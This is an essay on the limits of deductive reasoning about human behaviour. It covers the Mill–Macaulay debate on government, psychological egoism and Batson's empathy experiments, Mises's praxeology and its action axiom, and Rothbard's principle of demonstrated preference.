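# What deductive logic can and cannot establish about human behaviour

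## What a deduction can add to its premises

Deduction is reasoning in which anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves. Mathematicians work this way, but people who study human behaviour mostly rely on evidence, as when psychologists run experiments and economists collect prices and wages. A minority of economists and philosophers have nevertheless held that certain general laws of behaviour need no such evidence, because they follow solely from the fact that people act for purposes. Critics answer that this fact yields only definitions, or statements of the form "people who want this and face that will do the other", in which the theorist has stipulated the wants and the circumstances.

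The best-known attempt is praxeology, the name the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) gave to a science that deduces the general laws of human action from the concept of action. It starts from the action axiom, the statement that human beings act, that is, use means to pursue ends. Mises and later the American economist Murray Rothbard set out to derive laws of value, exchange and price from this axiom. They assumed nothing about which ends people pursue, so the laws are supposed to hold for both a miser and a martyr. Mises thought that statistics could no more refute such laws than a surveyor's measurements could refute a theorem of geometry.

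### The vocabulary

An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All bankers are misers; Ann is a banker; so Ann is a miser" is valid, and someone who has never met a banker can verify this. It is not sound, because some bankers are generous.

Other terms apply to single statements. A statement is a priori if people can know it without evidence from observation, and empirical if they need such evidence. It is analytic if it is true by the meanings of its words ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic if those meanings do not settle whether it is true ("bachelors eat out more than husbands do"). It is contingent if it is true but could have been false, and necessary if it could not have been false. These labels often apply together. "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, a priori and necessary, while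 the statement about eating out, if true, is synthetic, empirical and contingent. Some philosophers hold that a few truths are both synthetic and a priori, and the next section discusses whether the action axiom is one of them.

In describing behaviour, an option is a course of action open to a person. A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. A belief is anything the person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, including which options there are. An incentive is a consequence attached to an option that makes the option more or less attractive to someone with given preferences. A claim about incentives therefore always includes a claim about preferences. For example, a discount is an incentive only to people who care about money.

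### Why a forecast needs a premise that could have been false

Suppose that an argument is valid and that all its premises are necessary. Now pick any way things could have been, however remote. The premises are true there, because they are true everywhere. Validity rules out a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion is true there too. Since it made no difference which case we picked, the conclusion is true in all of them: it could not have been false either. In the notation of modal logic, where □ stands for "necessarily", P for the premises and C for the conclusion:

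From □(P → C) and □P, infer □C.

The same reasoning shows that a sound argument for a contingent conclusion needs at least one contingent premise. "Ann will order tea" is contingent because she could order coffee instead. If she did, the conclusion would be false, and any valid argument for it would have at least one false premise. So at least one premise could have been false, and if the argument is sound, that premise is true but contingent. A self-contradictory premise would also make the argument valid, because everything follows from a contradiction, but the argument could not be sound. Adding intermediate steps does not change this result, because the proof concerns only the starting premises and the conclusion.

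A parallel result holds for knowledge. If people can know every premise a priori and check every step by thinking, they can know the conclusion a priori too. A conclusion that only observation could establish therefore needs at least one premise from observation. This differs from the first result, which shows that a contingent conclusion needs a contingent premise but leaves open how anyone knows that premise. Nothing so far counts against a defender of praxeology who says that we know by reflection, without any survey, that people act.

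A theorist who would rather not defend a premise can move it into an if-clause. If C follows from P and Q together, then "if Q, then C" follows from P alone. Moving P as well gives "if P and Q, then C", which leaves no premise to defend. This statement cannot be false, because it only restates that the original argument was valid.

But the conditional is no longer a forecast, because it is just as true where nobody has those preferences or faces those incentives. To turn it back into a forecast, someone has to assert that P and Q are true, and they then need evidence for both.

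### Ann's tea

"Ann prefers tea to coffee, so she will order tea." Nobody would object to this in conversation, yet as it stands it is invalid. It is easy to describe a woman who prefers tea and orders coffee, and each such description exposes an auxiliary premise, which is a premise that a derivation needs beyond its official starting point, whether stated or hidden. At least five are missing:

1. Tea is on offer. The café may have run out.
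2. Ann knows that it is. Perhaps the board lists only coffees, and regulars know to ask.
3. The price does not deter her. She likes tea better, but perhaps not at three times the price of coffee.
4. No other motive outweighs the taste. She may be sleepy and want the caffeine, or her host may be proud of the coffee.
5. She acts on her ranking. People order out of habit, or say the wrong word to the waiter.

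Even these premises don't guarantee that Ann will order tea or coffee, since she might like lemonade better than either. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that she will order one of the two. She prefers the taste of tea, and premises 3 and 4 rule out anything that would reverse that preference, so she ranks ordering tea above ordering coffee, all things considered. Premises 1 and 2 establish that tea is an option and that she knows it, so by premise 5 she orders tea.

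All of these premises are contingent, but some are harder to check than others. Looking behind the counter is enough to settle the first. The fourth is much harder to check because it is a claim that something is absent, and there is no complete list of the motives that might be present.

There are two ways to avoid having to establish the premises. One is to state them as conditions, as in "If Ann prefers tea, tea is on offer, and the other premises hold, then she will order tea." This is certain, but it would still be true if Ann drank coffee every day. The other is to define "prefers" so that Ann prefers whichever drink she orders. Premises 3 to 5 are then unnecessary, because there is no gap between ranking and ordering. But nobody can know what Ann prefers until she has ordered, and "She prefers tea, so she will order tea" now has the same premise and conclusion.

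### James Mill and Macaulay, 1829

A famous quarrel concerned that second move. In 1820 James Mill, a Scottish philosopher, ally of the reformer Jeremy Bentham and father of John Stuart Mill, published an essay that derived the right form of government from human nature. The essay also appears as the article *Government* in the 1842 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and its argument is roughly as follows. Most of what people want comes from labour, and there is not enough for everybody. Anyone who lacks something therefore has an inducement to take it from someone weaker, and governments exist to prevent this. But if one man will rob his neighbour when he can, so will a group of rulers or a king, since becoming a ruler does not change a man's nature. Mill wrote that the unfitness of an aristocracy to govern "rests on demonstration", and he made the same case against monarchy.

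Mill considered the obvious objection that rulers might take all they want and then leave everyone else in peace. He answered that a ruler wants other people to act as he wishes. He argued that this desire has no limit, so neither does the ruler's desire for the means to reward and frighten them. His remedy was representative government, with terms short enough to keep the representatives' interests identical with the community's.

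Mill knew that history did not clearly support his conclusion. He admitted that the Danes had an absolute monarchy and were as well governed as any people in Europe. He took this as a reason to stop looking at the surface of history and to reason from basic human motives instead.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, later a celebrated historian, attacked the essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829 and followed up with two more pieces that year. His attack, reprinted in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay, Vol. 2* (Macaulay, 2000), is abusive but well reasoned. The only proposition about human nature he knew to be true without exception was that men always act from self-interest, and he called it "identical", meaning that it merely repeats itself. It means only that people, if they can, will do as they choose. One man skips dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand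 pounds, another runs into debt to give balls, and a third risks his life to save an enemy. All three act from self-interest in this sense, so the principle doesn't help predict which of these things a man will do. Macaulay compared it to the reasoning "there is a shower; whatever is, is; therefore there is a shower", which is sound but teaches nothing. If "self-interest" is narrowed to exclude any motive that people actually have, the principle becomes informative but false.

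Macaulay argues that Mill's essay gets its results by using such words first in one sense and then in another. Mill's first premise is that men will seize the objects of their desire if they can. Nobody can deny this if an object of desire is just "a thing which a man will procure if he can", but Mill then reasons as if the objects of desire were the things one gets by plunder. Neither meaning gives him both of the premises he needs. On the wide meaning, he still has to show that rulers desire plunder above everything else, and he offers no evidence of it. The narrow meaning makes it true by definition that rulers desire plunder, but the first premise then says that all men plunder whenever they can, which is plainly false.

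To show how little the form of proof guaranteed, Macaulay built a theorem from remarks in Mill's other essays. Its premises are that no rulers will do what gives them pain, that the people's ill will gives them pain, and that everything that hurts the people excites their ill will. It follows that no rulers will ever do anything that hurts the people. The parody is valid, and its conclusion is the opposite of Mill's. The two sets of premises cannot all be true, and the obvious diagnosis is that each set treats half of people's motives as the whole. Combining the halves requires knowing which is stronger, and Macaulay thought that this had no general answer even for one close friend. The answer depends on how much money and ill will are involved and on the person's situation. Most people in need would put up with a few sneers for a large sum, but few people in comfort would accept public hatred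 for a trifle.

The *Westminster Review*, the journal of Bentham's circle, defended Mill. Its reviewer allowed that there may be exceptions, but maintained that as a rule men use power as badly as they dare. Macaulay replied that a single exception refutes a deduced rule, though not a rule drawn from experience. Snow one August hardly changes what we expect the next August, but a single right-angled triangle that did not fit Euclid's theorem would disprove it.

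The reviewer then pointed out that Mill had predicted plunder and terror only where "nothing checks" the ruler. This is the if-clause again, and Macaulay saw how it weakened the doctrine. Unless someone estimates the strength of the checks, the doctrine is only that governments will oppress unless they abstain from oppressing. One could just as well claim that all rulers govern well unless some motive interferes. John Stuart Mill later used his account of tendencies to answer whether claims with such a clause can still be informative.

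Others have defended James Mill better than the reviewer did. Mill himself did not reply until 1835, when, according to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, he wrote that people are moved "mainly if not exclusively" by self-interest, a weaker and more believable claim. His son thought he should simply have said that he was writing an article for parliamentary reform and not a scientific treatise. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government*, a reading list, calls the theory a "worst-case model". On that reading, much of Macaulay's history does not count against it, since one can want a constitution that would withstand a thief without believing that every king is one. That policy is sensible, but it differs from Mill's conclusion, which was about what rulers will do, and it needs its own premise about how much harm a bad ruler does compared with the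 precautions. The political theorist Brian Barry, quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, doubted that Mill had oversimplified any more than David Ricardo did in economics; later writers refined Ricardo's ideas, but nobody refined Mill's for well over a century.

Macaulay also overreached when he declared it "utterly impossible" to deduce the science of government from the principles of human nature. His arguments count against deductions from empty principles and from false universal ones, but not against a deduction from a true, contingent premise of modest scope, provided that someone has established it.

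### Is every act selfish?

His dilemma applies almost unchanged to psychological egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Egoists can allow that people help each other, as long as the help is a means to their own welfare. In *Psychological Egoism* (2011), the philosopher Joshua May gives the case of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning building. An egoist has to say that Pam was after some benefit to herself, whether or not she was aware of it.

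A harder case is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist may suggest that he could not have lived with the guilt. That could be true of some soldiers, but this is no reason to think it true of all, and a man who would feel guilty presumably already cares about something besides himself. Many egoists then argue instead that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, so he was pursuing his own interest.

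If a person's interest is the satisfaction of all her preferences, whatever they are, then every intentional act is self-interested and no observation could show otherwise. The claim that people act in their own interest is then what Macaulay called an identical proposition, one that is true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade with one who pushes somebody else onto it. Both did what they most wanted, so this definition makes them equally selfish, and the word "selfish" no longer distinguishes them. The argument relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "his own desire". Every desire that moves me is mine because I have it, but it need not be about me. James Rachels made a related point in a passage that Queensborough Community College's *Teleological Theories* quotes. If Abraham Lincoln got peace of mind from rescuing some piglets,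 that shows he was kind, because a selfish man would not have cared about them.

Egoism that makes a substantive claim about motives, by contrast, can be tested, and the psychologist Daniel Batson tested it. He and his colleagues had found that people who feel more empathy help more. Batson compared several egoistic explanations of this finding, one at a time, with the hypothesis that empathy produces a desire to help for its own sake. If empathic people help to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily end it without helping. If they fear blame, they should help less when they believe nobody will find out. If they fear guilt, they should help less when they believe few others have volunteered, which should make refusal easier to live with. They helped no less in any of these cases. Their mood also depended on whether they believed help was needed, rather than on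 whether they had done the helping, as it should have if they wanted the good feeling of having helped.

These results are not quite conclusive. Participants may have doubted that leaving the room would end their distress, although a later experiment designed to meet this objection also favoured Batson. A more elaborate egoistic hypothesis might still fit the data. But the egoist's claim is universal, so one unselfish motive is enough to refute it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the experiments "very bad news" for the view. The most defensible form of egoism is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism", which holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when family, friends or a favourite cause will benefit. This view is plausible and substantive, but nobody can deduce from it what a particular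 person will do on a given day.

### What is left for deduction to do

In one sense a valid argument adds nothing to its premises, because they already rule out every case that its conclusion rules out. But it can still teach people something, because they do not immediately see everything that their premises imply. Someone can accept Euclid's axioms for years without suspecting that the Pythagorean theorem follows from them.

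Macaulay scorned Mill's deductive method but used it well. Mill held that the few who hold power will use it for themselves, and his remedy was to elect representatives. Macaulay replied that representatives are also a few people who hold power, so by Mill's own principle they might vote themselves terms of ten years, or seats for life. Mill had not noticed this consequence, and Macaulay needed no facts about any actual parliament to find it.

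Deduction also exposes contradictions. James Mill held that each person is the best judge of his own interests and that people abuse unchecked power, but he would have excluded women from voting on the ground that their fathers and husbands shared their interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Thompson pointed out in 1825 that Mill's premises led to votes for women. Mill had to give up at least one of his statements, but logic alone could not determine which.

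One can also find out which premise a conclusion depends on by weakening the premises one at a time. Mill had argued that either men are inclined to plunder each other or government is unnecessary, and that if they are so inclined, kings will plunder too. Macaulay asked how many men this meant. Government is necessary even if only *some* people will rob their neighbours. But to prove that kings will rob their subjects, Mill needed *all* people to be inclined to plunder, or at least those who become kings, and a man who already has every comfort may be less tempted than one who can barely buy bread. The case against monarchy therefore depends on a premise about what people do once they have power. Macaulay asked where Mill had got this premise, since it could only have come from experience. If that experience included the conduct of rulers, Mill had learned about human nature partly by studying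 governments, and could hardly claim to have deduced the science of government from human nature. If it did not, he was predicting what rulers will do from what people do in other situations, although the conduct of rulers was better evidence and close at hand.

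## The claim that people act, and how it is known

Macaulay had asked James Mill where he got his premise about what people do once they have power. Mises started from a premise that looks much safer, that people act, and thought anyone could know it by reflecting on what acting is. How safe the premise is depends on what "act" covers and on whether the claim is about everyone and everything they do.

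### What Mises counted as action

The first chapter of Mises's *Human Action* (1949), which Mises Daily's *Acting Man* reprints, defines human action as purposeful behaviour and contrasts it with reflexes and the body's other involuntary responses. Mises gave three conditions for it:

1. The person feels some uneasiness, which means only that she is not fully content with how things are.
2. She imagines a state of affairs that would suit her better.
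3. She expects that doing something can remove the uneasiness, or at least relieve it.

A farmer who looks at the clouds and wishes for sun is uneasy and can picture a better day, but he doesn't believe he can change the weather, so he is only wishing. If he comes to believe a ritual will bring the sun, and performs it, he acts, even if the ritual doesn't work. Mises gave the example of a peasant who wants a rich crop and may perform magical rites, offer a candle to his patron saint or spread more fertiliser. All of these are actions, because the peasant believes they will help.

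The concept is wide in other ways too. A man in a rage acts, because he still weighs what he wants against what he would lose by it, although badly. A murderer who is unaware of his own motive also acts. Even idleness can be action, since according to Mises a man who puts up with what he could change acts no less than one who changes it. But newborn babies do not act. People whom a defect has left permanently unfit for any action do not act either, and Mises called them "practically not human".

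That remark creates a problem for the axiom "human beings act", which is meant to hold for everybody, everywhere. If those who cannot act do not count as human, the axiom is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", but if they do count, it has exceptions. Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, offers a more careful wording: human individuals, and nothing else we know of, at least sometimes choose goals and use means that they think are suited to those goals. Adding "at least sometimes" makes the claim far easier to believe, but it is still false of a baby who dies within hours of birth, unless "human individual" excludes such babies.

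### The argument from denial

Followers of Mises often defend the axiom by arguing that nobody can deny it without refuting himself. Hoppe (1995), in *Economic Science and the Austrian Method*, argues roughly as follows. Someone who tries to disprove the axiom has a goal. He pursues it with means, such as his voice and his time, that he could have used for other things. He is therefore acting, and his conduct is a counterexample to his claim that the axiom is false.

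This is a good argument for a very small conclusion. Compare four claims:

- The denier is acting now.
- Every human being acts at some time.
- Most of what people do is action.
- Everything that a waking adult does is action.

Denying that people act is itself an action, but this shows only that the denier acts. A man who says that babies do not act is acting when he says it, and his remark is consistent with that. The same is true of a man who complains that he spent most of the morning doing things for no purpose. Refuting either man would require evidence about how babies behave or how the morning was spent.

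Even the small conclusion is not a necessary truth in the sense of the previous section. "I am not speaking" is false whenever anyone says it aloud, yet it is true of most people most of the time. "Nobody acts" likewise cannot be true while somebody is asserting it, but it would have been true if no creature capable of acting had ever existed. Walter Block, an American economist and a pupil of Rothbard's, comes close to granting this. In *The synthetic a priori. Rejoinder to Linsbichler* (2025), he imagines that human beings never evolved and that the wind happened to blow some leaves into the shape of the words "man acts". He says the statement would then be an empirical claim, and a false one. If so, the axiom could have been false, which makes it contingent. Hoppe argues that nobody could observe a situation without action, since observing is itself an action. That is true, but people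 can consistently describe a situation that nobody observed, as geologists do when they describe the Earth before humans existed.

The argument also relies on the premise that making a denial is an action. A sceptic who thinks purposes are a myth could reject this premise and describe her own speech as noise produced by nerves and muscles. Hoppe cannot refute her just by pointing to the speech, because he holds that we observe only bodily movements, never actions. He can answer that she is giving reasons in order to convince someone. This is a strong answer to a sceptic who keeps arguing, since she would have to claim that she is offering reasons while denying that she is doing anything for a purpose, but it does not apply to people who are not arguing.

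Mises tried to extend the point to the audience. He wrote that whoever asks questions or tries to persuade relies on the logical structure of reason that all people share. Speakers no doubt do rely on it, but they can be mistaken about whether a listener shares it. In the chapter that Mises Daily reprints, Mises was more cautious, and admitted that nobody can give conclusive evidence that the categories of his own action are the same as everyone else's. He relied instead on the success of treating other people as thinking and acting beings, and wrote that daily experience proves that they are. That is excellent evidence, but it comes from experience. It supports the claim about other people much better than the argument from denial does.

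### What sort of truth it is

Nobody in this dispute seriously doubts that people act. The parties disagree about whether this axiom is the kind of truth that could protect a theory from contrary observations.

Mises wanted the claim that people act to be as certain as mathematics and also to be about the real world. These aims are hard to reconcile, because he conceded that purely deductive reasoning produces only "tautologies and analytic judgments", however instructive. To explain why such reasoning should fit what people really do, he argued that action and reason have a common source and are even two aspects of the same thing, so reason can discover the essential features of action by examining itself. He also argued that we need the concept of action before we can have any experience of other people's dealings. For example, someone without the idea of a medium of exchange would see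 coins only as round plates of metal.

Mises was right that nobody can recognise a purchase without the concept of a purpose, but having a concept does not guarantee that it applies. A woman who hears a noise downstairs needs the concept of a burglar to suspect one, even if her cat made the noise.

Mises wanted a synthetic a priori truth. Immanuel Kant thought that arithmetic, geometry and the principle that every event has a cause were of this kind, and Hoppe adds the action axiom. An old objection to Kant is that the outside world need not conform to truths about how our minds must work. Hoppe replies that a mind belongs to a person who acts, and that acting puts the mind in contact with the physical world, so ends and means are features of reality as much as of thought. This is persuasive about one's own actions. A woman who picks up a cup knows her purpose without inferring it from the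 movement of her arm, but a man watching her has to infer it, as does anyone who theorises about other people.

Rothbard accepted the axiom but not the Kantian account of it. *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"* (Rothbard, 1957) draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas and calls the axiom a law of reality, and in that sense empirical, whereas Mises had considered it a law of thought. Rothbard still called it "a priori" because nobody can conceive of its being false, its evidence comes from universal inner experience and not from the senses, and we need it before we can make sense of complex historical events. He thought the classification mattered much less than the fact that the axiom is self-evident.

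The difficulty is the word "universal", because Rothbard had inner experience only of himself. In a passage that Block quotes, Linsbichler grants that Rothbard knows with certainty that he himself has goals, but asks how he could get from there to a necessary truth about everybody else. Block answers that supposing a human being who does not act is like supposing a square circle. He challenges Linsbichler to produce one, and says that only a dead human being would qualify. But Mises had already said that a newborn child does not act. Block could also follow Mises in saying that a newborn is not yet fully human, but that would make the axiom true by definition, which is the view he is attacking.

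Linsbichler recommends that very view. On his account the axiom is analytic: we choose a vocabulary for describing people in which "human beings act" is true by the rules of that vocabulary. Other vocabularies are possible, and no observation or intuition conclusively rules them out. We choose this one for practical reasons, because it is close to ordinary speech and because social scientists get good results with it. Once we have chosen it, the axiom is beyond dispute inside it, while the choice itself remains open to argument and partly to evidence. (Another philosopher, Oliva Córdoba, also regards the axiom as analytic but thinks that there is a correct grasp of the concept of action, so that we are not free to choose.)

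Block objects that an analytic statement contains no information about the world, and that this version gives up half the power of the synthetic a priori. He is right that it gives this up, but praxeologists lose nothing if they never had it, and neither inner experience nor the argument from denial seems to have provided it.

*In Defense of Extreme (Fallibilistic) Apriorism* (1996), by the philosopher Barry Smith, tries to keep the synthetic a priori while dropping the claim to certainty. Smith starts from a simple example: if A is part of B, and B is part of C, then A is part of C. We don't learn this from observation. Smith argues that it also isn't a rule of language or something human minds impose on things, because it would hold for the parts of a stone in a world without language or minds. He concludes that the world itself has a priori structures, and he counts praxeology among the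 disciplines that might describe some of them.

Smith denies, however, that our knowledge of these structures is infallible. Scientists have had to revise assumptions they made before any experiment, as when physics changed the standing of Euclid's geometry. His view also explains how rival systems can each claim an a priori foundation, which is a difficulty for the other accounts. On Smith's account, at least one of the systems rests on a misreading of the structure, and people should choose between them by a mixture of reasoning and evidence, as they would between any two scientific hypotheses. This is probably the easiest to defend of the accounts that keep the synthetic a priori. But it gives no one grounds to dismiss an awkward finding without examining it, since the finding might be a sign that they have misread the structure.

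Cristian López and Michael Esfeld, philosophers at the University of Lausanne, offer a more recent defence in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori* (2025). They draw on the Pittsburgh School, a group of philosophers who explain thought and action by the norms to which people hold one another. For example, someone who calls a raised arm a vote treats the person who raised it as answerable for it. Others may ask for her reasons, and she may have voted wrongly or out of turn. Measuring the arm's movement cannot show any of this. They conclude that the methods of empirical science cannot identify human action, and that only someone who takes up a normative stance can.

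They explain better than Hoppe does why even a complete description of movements is not a description of an action, but they do less to show that observation is unnecessary. Whether it is fair to hold a particular person answerable depends on whether she was awake, whether she understood the question and whether somebody else was lifting her arm, and courts decide such things by hearing witnesses.

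### How much of the theory is a priori

Both critics and admirers call Mises and Rothbard extreme apriorists. The philosopher Scott Scheall, whose analysis Linsbichler summarises, separates three questions that this label combines: how much of the theory its defenders hold a priori, how they justify doing so, and how certain they claim to be. Linsbichler finds even Mises and Rothbard fairly moderate on the first question, because only the axiom itself is a priori and very little follows from it without further premises. They are extreme on the other two, since they appeal to an inner experience that they treat as possibly infallible.

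Block says that a statement cannot be partly a priori, just as a woman cannot be partly pregnant. That may be true of a single statement, but a theory contains many, and one can ask how many of them are a priori. Block disagrees with Linsbichler on this question too. He holds that Austrian economics, the school of Mises and Rothbard, contains numerous synthetic a priori truths besides the axiom, and he cites a list by Hoppe that includes the effect of minimum wage laws on employment.

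Rothbard's own account of his premises tells against this. Besides the axiom, Rothbard listed four postulates, which he called empirical:

1. Resources, both natural and human, vary. The division of labour and the market follow from this.
2. Leisure is a consumer good, so people value free time for its own sake.
3. People exchange indirectly, by means of money.
4. Firms always aim at the greatest money profit.

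He thought the general theory needed only the first two, and strictly speaking only the variety of resources. The postulates about money and profit limit the analysis to particular circumstances. But he regarded the empirical premises as so broad and obvious that nobody could falsify them in practice, and he claimed that the laws he deduced from them were absolutely true.

A premise can be obvious without being necessary. Block complains that Linsbichler describes no situation in which these further premises would be false, but Rothbard had already described one when he wrote that "we may conceive of a world where resources are not varied". Mises made the same admission about the burden of labour. A theorem that depends on such a premise is therefore not a priori as it stands. Linsbichler points out that people can know it a priori only if they move the empirical premises into an if-clause,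 as in the café example. This matters little when the premise is that resources vary, which is about as safe as a contingent premise can be.

Unlike the claim that people act, the profit postulate has exceptions. Rothbard gave the example of an entrepreneur who knowingly accepts a lower profit in order to employ a ne'er-do-well nephew. The entrepreneur still maximises what Rothbard called his psychic profit, because providing for the nephew is worth the money to him. But Rothbard admitted that laws deduced from the pursuit of money do not apply to such a man. He defended the postulate on the ground that enough entrepreneurs pursue money enough of the time for the theory to be useful. That is an estimate of how many people have a certain motive and how often they act on it. It may well be correct, but he could not have deduced it from the fact that people act.

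### Evidence about automatic behaviour

None of these accounts shows how often people act. Mises himself observed that most of a man's daily behaviour is simple routine, and some psychologists go further and argue that much of it happens without any purpose the person could report.

Famous evidence for this came from an experiment on priming, the influence of a cue that people do not recognise as a cue. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows gave students jumbled sentences to put in order. Some students' sentences contained words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", and those students then walked more slowly down the corridor on their way out. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants, timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no such effect. When they led the people running the sessions to expect slow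 walkers, participants did walk more slowly, which suggests that the experimenters' expectations had somehow influenced them.

Failures of this kind have weakened the case that unnoticed cues govern much of what people do, but they do not show that all behaviour is purposeful. Even if the original result had held up, it would have been a weak objection to Mises. The students were walking because the session was over and they were leaving, and the result concerned only their speed.

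In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock face when they first felt the urge. The reported urge came about a fifth of a second before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp had recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, starting about a third of a second before the urge. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out afterwards.

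In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential, the steady rise in brain activity seen before a movement. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers who line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them will then see this rise, even though no decision had been made when it began. If this is right, the readiness potential is not evidence of an early unconscious decision.

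A praxeologist can accept either reading. Mises defined action by its aim and left its causes to psychology, which is why he could count the murderer with the hidden motive as acting. Libet's subjects flexed their wrists because they had agreed to take part, a purpose they had formed well before the recording began. At most, the experiment casts doubt on whether a conscious choice determined exactly when each movement occurred.

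This reply saves the axiom by making it compatible with almost any account of what causes behaviour, so it leaves a great deal unexplained. *Praxeology, Experimental Economics and the Process of Choice*, a *Review of Austrian Economics* article sympathetic to Mises, calls the axiom incomplete because it sets aside how people decide. It recommends studying that process alongside praxeology, including the gap between what people intend and what they do.

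Habits are harder for Mises than laboratory cues, because there are so many of them. His answer would be that a person who could interrupt a habit and does not is acting, just as a person who lets a reflex run when he could suppress it is acting. The axiom then still covers most routine behaviour, provided that the person really could have interrupted it. If a man coughs during a quiet passage at a concert, the cough is an action on Mises's definition if and only if he could have held it back. Whether he could have depends on the state of his throat, so we cannot find out by reflecting on the concept of action.

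### Deciding that something is an action

In a passage reprinted in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, Mises wrote that the concept of action is sharp, although it may be hard to say whether some behaviour counts as action. According to Linsbichler, the axiom does not help with such cases. Mises left them to *Verstehen*, the German term for the understanding that historians, and everyone else, use to work out what other people mean by what they do. Such understanding depends on experience of the people concerned.

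Block agrees that the axiom cannot separate actions from mere behaviour, and says that doing so takes human intelligence. He doesn't think this counts against the axiom, since the law of non-contradiction cannot by itself show whether a given text is coherent either. The comparison is not quite fair, because a reader can often find a contradiction just by thinking about the text, but cannot tell just by thinking whether a stranger's cough was a signal to a friend.

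Hoppe's method requires the economist to describe a situation before deducing anything about the real world. The description must present particular people as actors and specify their goals and the things they use as means. Conclusions drawn from an imaginary situation hold only for an imaginary world, so the economist has to identify the situation as real before applying them to ours. The economist has to do this even though Hoppe has said that actions cannot be observed.

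People routinely tell actions from reflexes, and a remark of Mises's suggests how. He argued that people in a passion still act, because the threat of severe punishment deters some of them. So one sign of an action is that it changes when its consequences change. A reflex doesn't, so a patient's knee kicks when a doctor taps it even if the patient will be fined for kicking. A man who raises his hand at an auction may be bidding or waving to a friend. The difference matters to an economist because, as Block himself notes, if buying were like sneezing, it would no longer follow that the buyer expects to gain. If the man lowers his hand as the price goes up, he was probably bidding, and an auctioneer who is still unsure can ask him.

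## From an act to a preference

Suppose the man at the auction was bidding and won a clock for £40. It seems to follow that he would rather have the clock than the £40. Economists of every school reason like this, and Rothbard (1956) tried to rebuild the theory of value on this inference in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*.

### Rothbard's rule

Rothbard's principle of demonstrated preference is that "actual choice reveals, or demonstrates, a man's preferences". If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, he ranked the concert higher at that moment. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to any other use he could have found for the money. We don't need to know what the next best use was. Megger (2024) points out in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis* that Rothbard assumes there was one.

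The economist Alan Sweezy had objected that an earlier version of this idea, "each individual acts as he desires", amounts to "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replied that people, unlike stones, move because they want something, so the statement does add something. That is true, but it adds only that some desire was behind the act. If the act is our only evidence of which desire it was, we are back to the café example, where Ann prefers whichever drink she orders. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, makes a similar complaint about theories that allow preferences only among the immediate objects of choice. On such theories, whatever David chose, the explanation would always be that he preferred it to the alternatives.

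Rothbard said "demonstrated" because the American economist Paul Samuelson had already used the term "revealed preference". Samuelson meant a ranking inferred from several choices, assuming that tastes stayed the same between them. Rothbard saw no reason to assume this. A person who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A all at once is inconsistent, but one who ranks A above B on Monday and B above A on Tuesday may just have changed his mind, which is not irrational. Rothbard concluded that "no valid theory can be built on a constancy assumption".

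This caution is a serious limitation, because it means that a demonstrated preference is a fact about a past choice and cannot be used to predict the next one. If a man chose the concert on Friday, Rothbard's principle does not allow anyone to conclude that he will choose it on Saturday, even with the same programme and the same film showing next door. Fegley and Israel (2024) accept this on Rothbard's behalf in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, writing that what we learn about preferences in one situation "cannot be extrapolated to other situations".

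A forecast also needs the premise that tastes will last long enough. Hausman lists this as a separate axiom of the theory of choice. He grants that it is sometimes false, but thinks it is a reasonable exaggeration when someone is choosing a car from a short list. Rothbard was right that nobody can deduce it from the fact that people act, so it should be checked case by case, and it is often true. For example, most people who took sugar in their coffee yesterday will take it today.

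### The man without an umbrella

A man leaves home one morning without an umbrella. Here are three explanations:

| | What he wants | What he expects | The options he has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes rain | To get wet | Rain | Taking the umbrella or leaving it |
| He expects sun | To stay dry with his hands free | Sun | Taking the umbrella or leaving it |
| He forgot he owns one | To stay dry | Rain | Going out as he is or staying in |

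In every row, the man preferred leaving as he did to anything else he had in mind, which satisfies Rothbard's rule. But the forgetful man's choice doesn't show how he feels about umbrellas, because taking one did not occur to him.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If a neighbour calls out that heavy rain is on the way, the rain-lover walks on and the man who expected sun goes back for his umbrella. The forgetful man already knew about the rain, and keeps walking until something reminds him of his umbrella.

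We could therefore learn more by watching what he does next, but only with further assumptions. If he goes back, we have to assume that he believed the neighbour, and that he hadn't been a rain-lover who changed his mind on the doorstep. Rothbard refused to make the second assumption, that preferences stay constant. We could also ask him, but Rothbard distrusted questionnaires, partly because people may lie. Hausman notes that even the words "I believe that P" are evidence of a belief only if the speaker aims to tell the truth, so asking him also requires a premise about what he wants.

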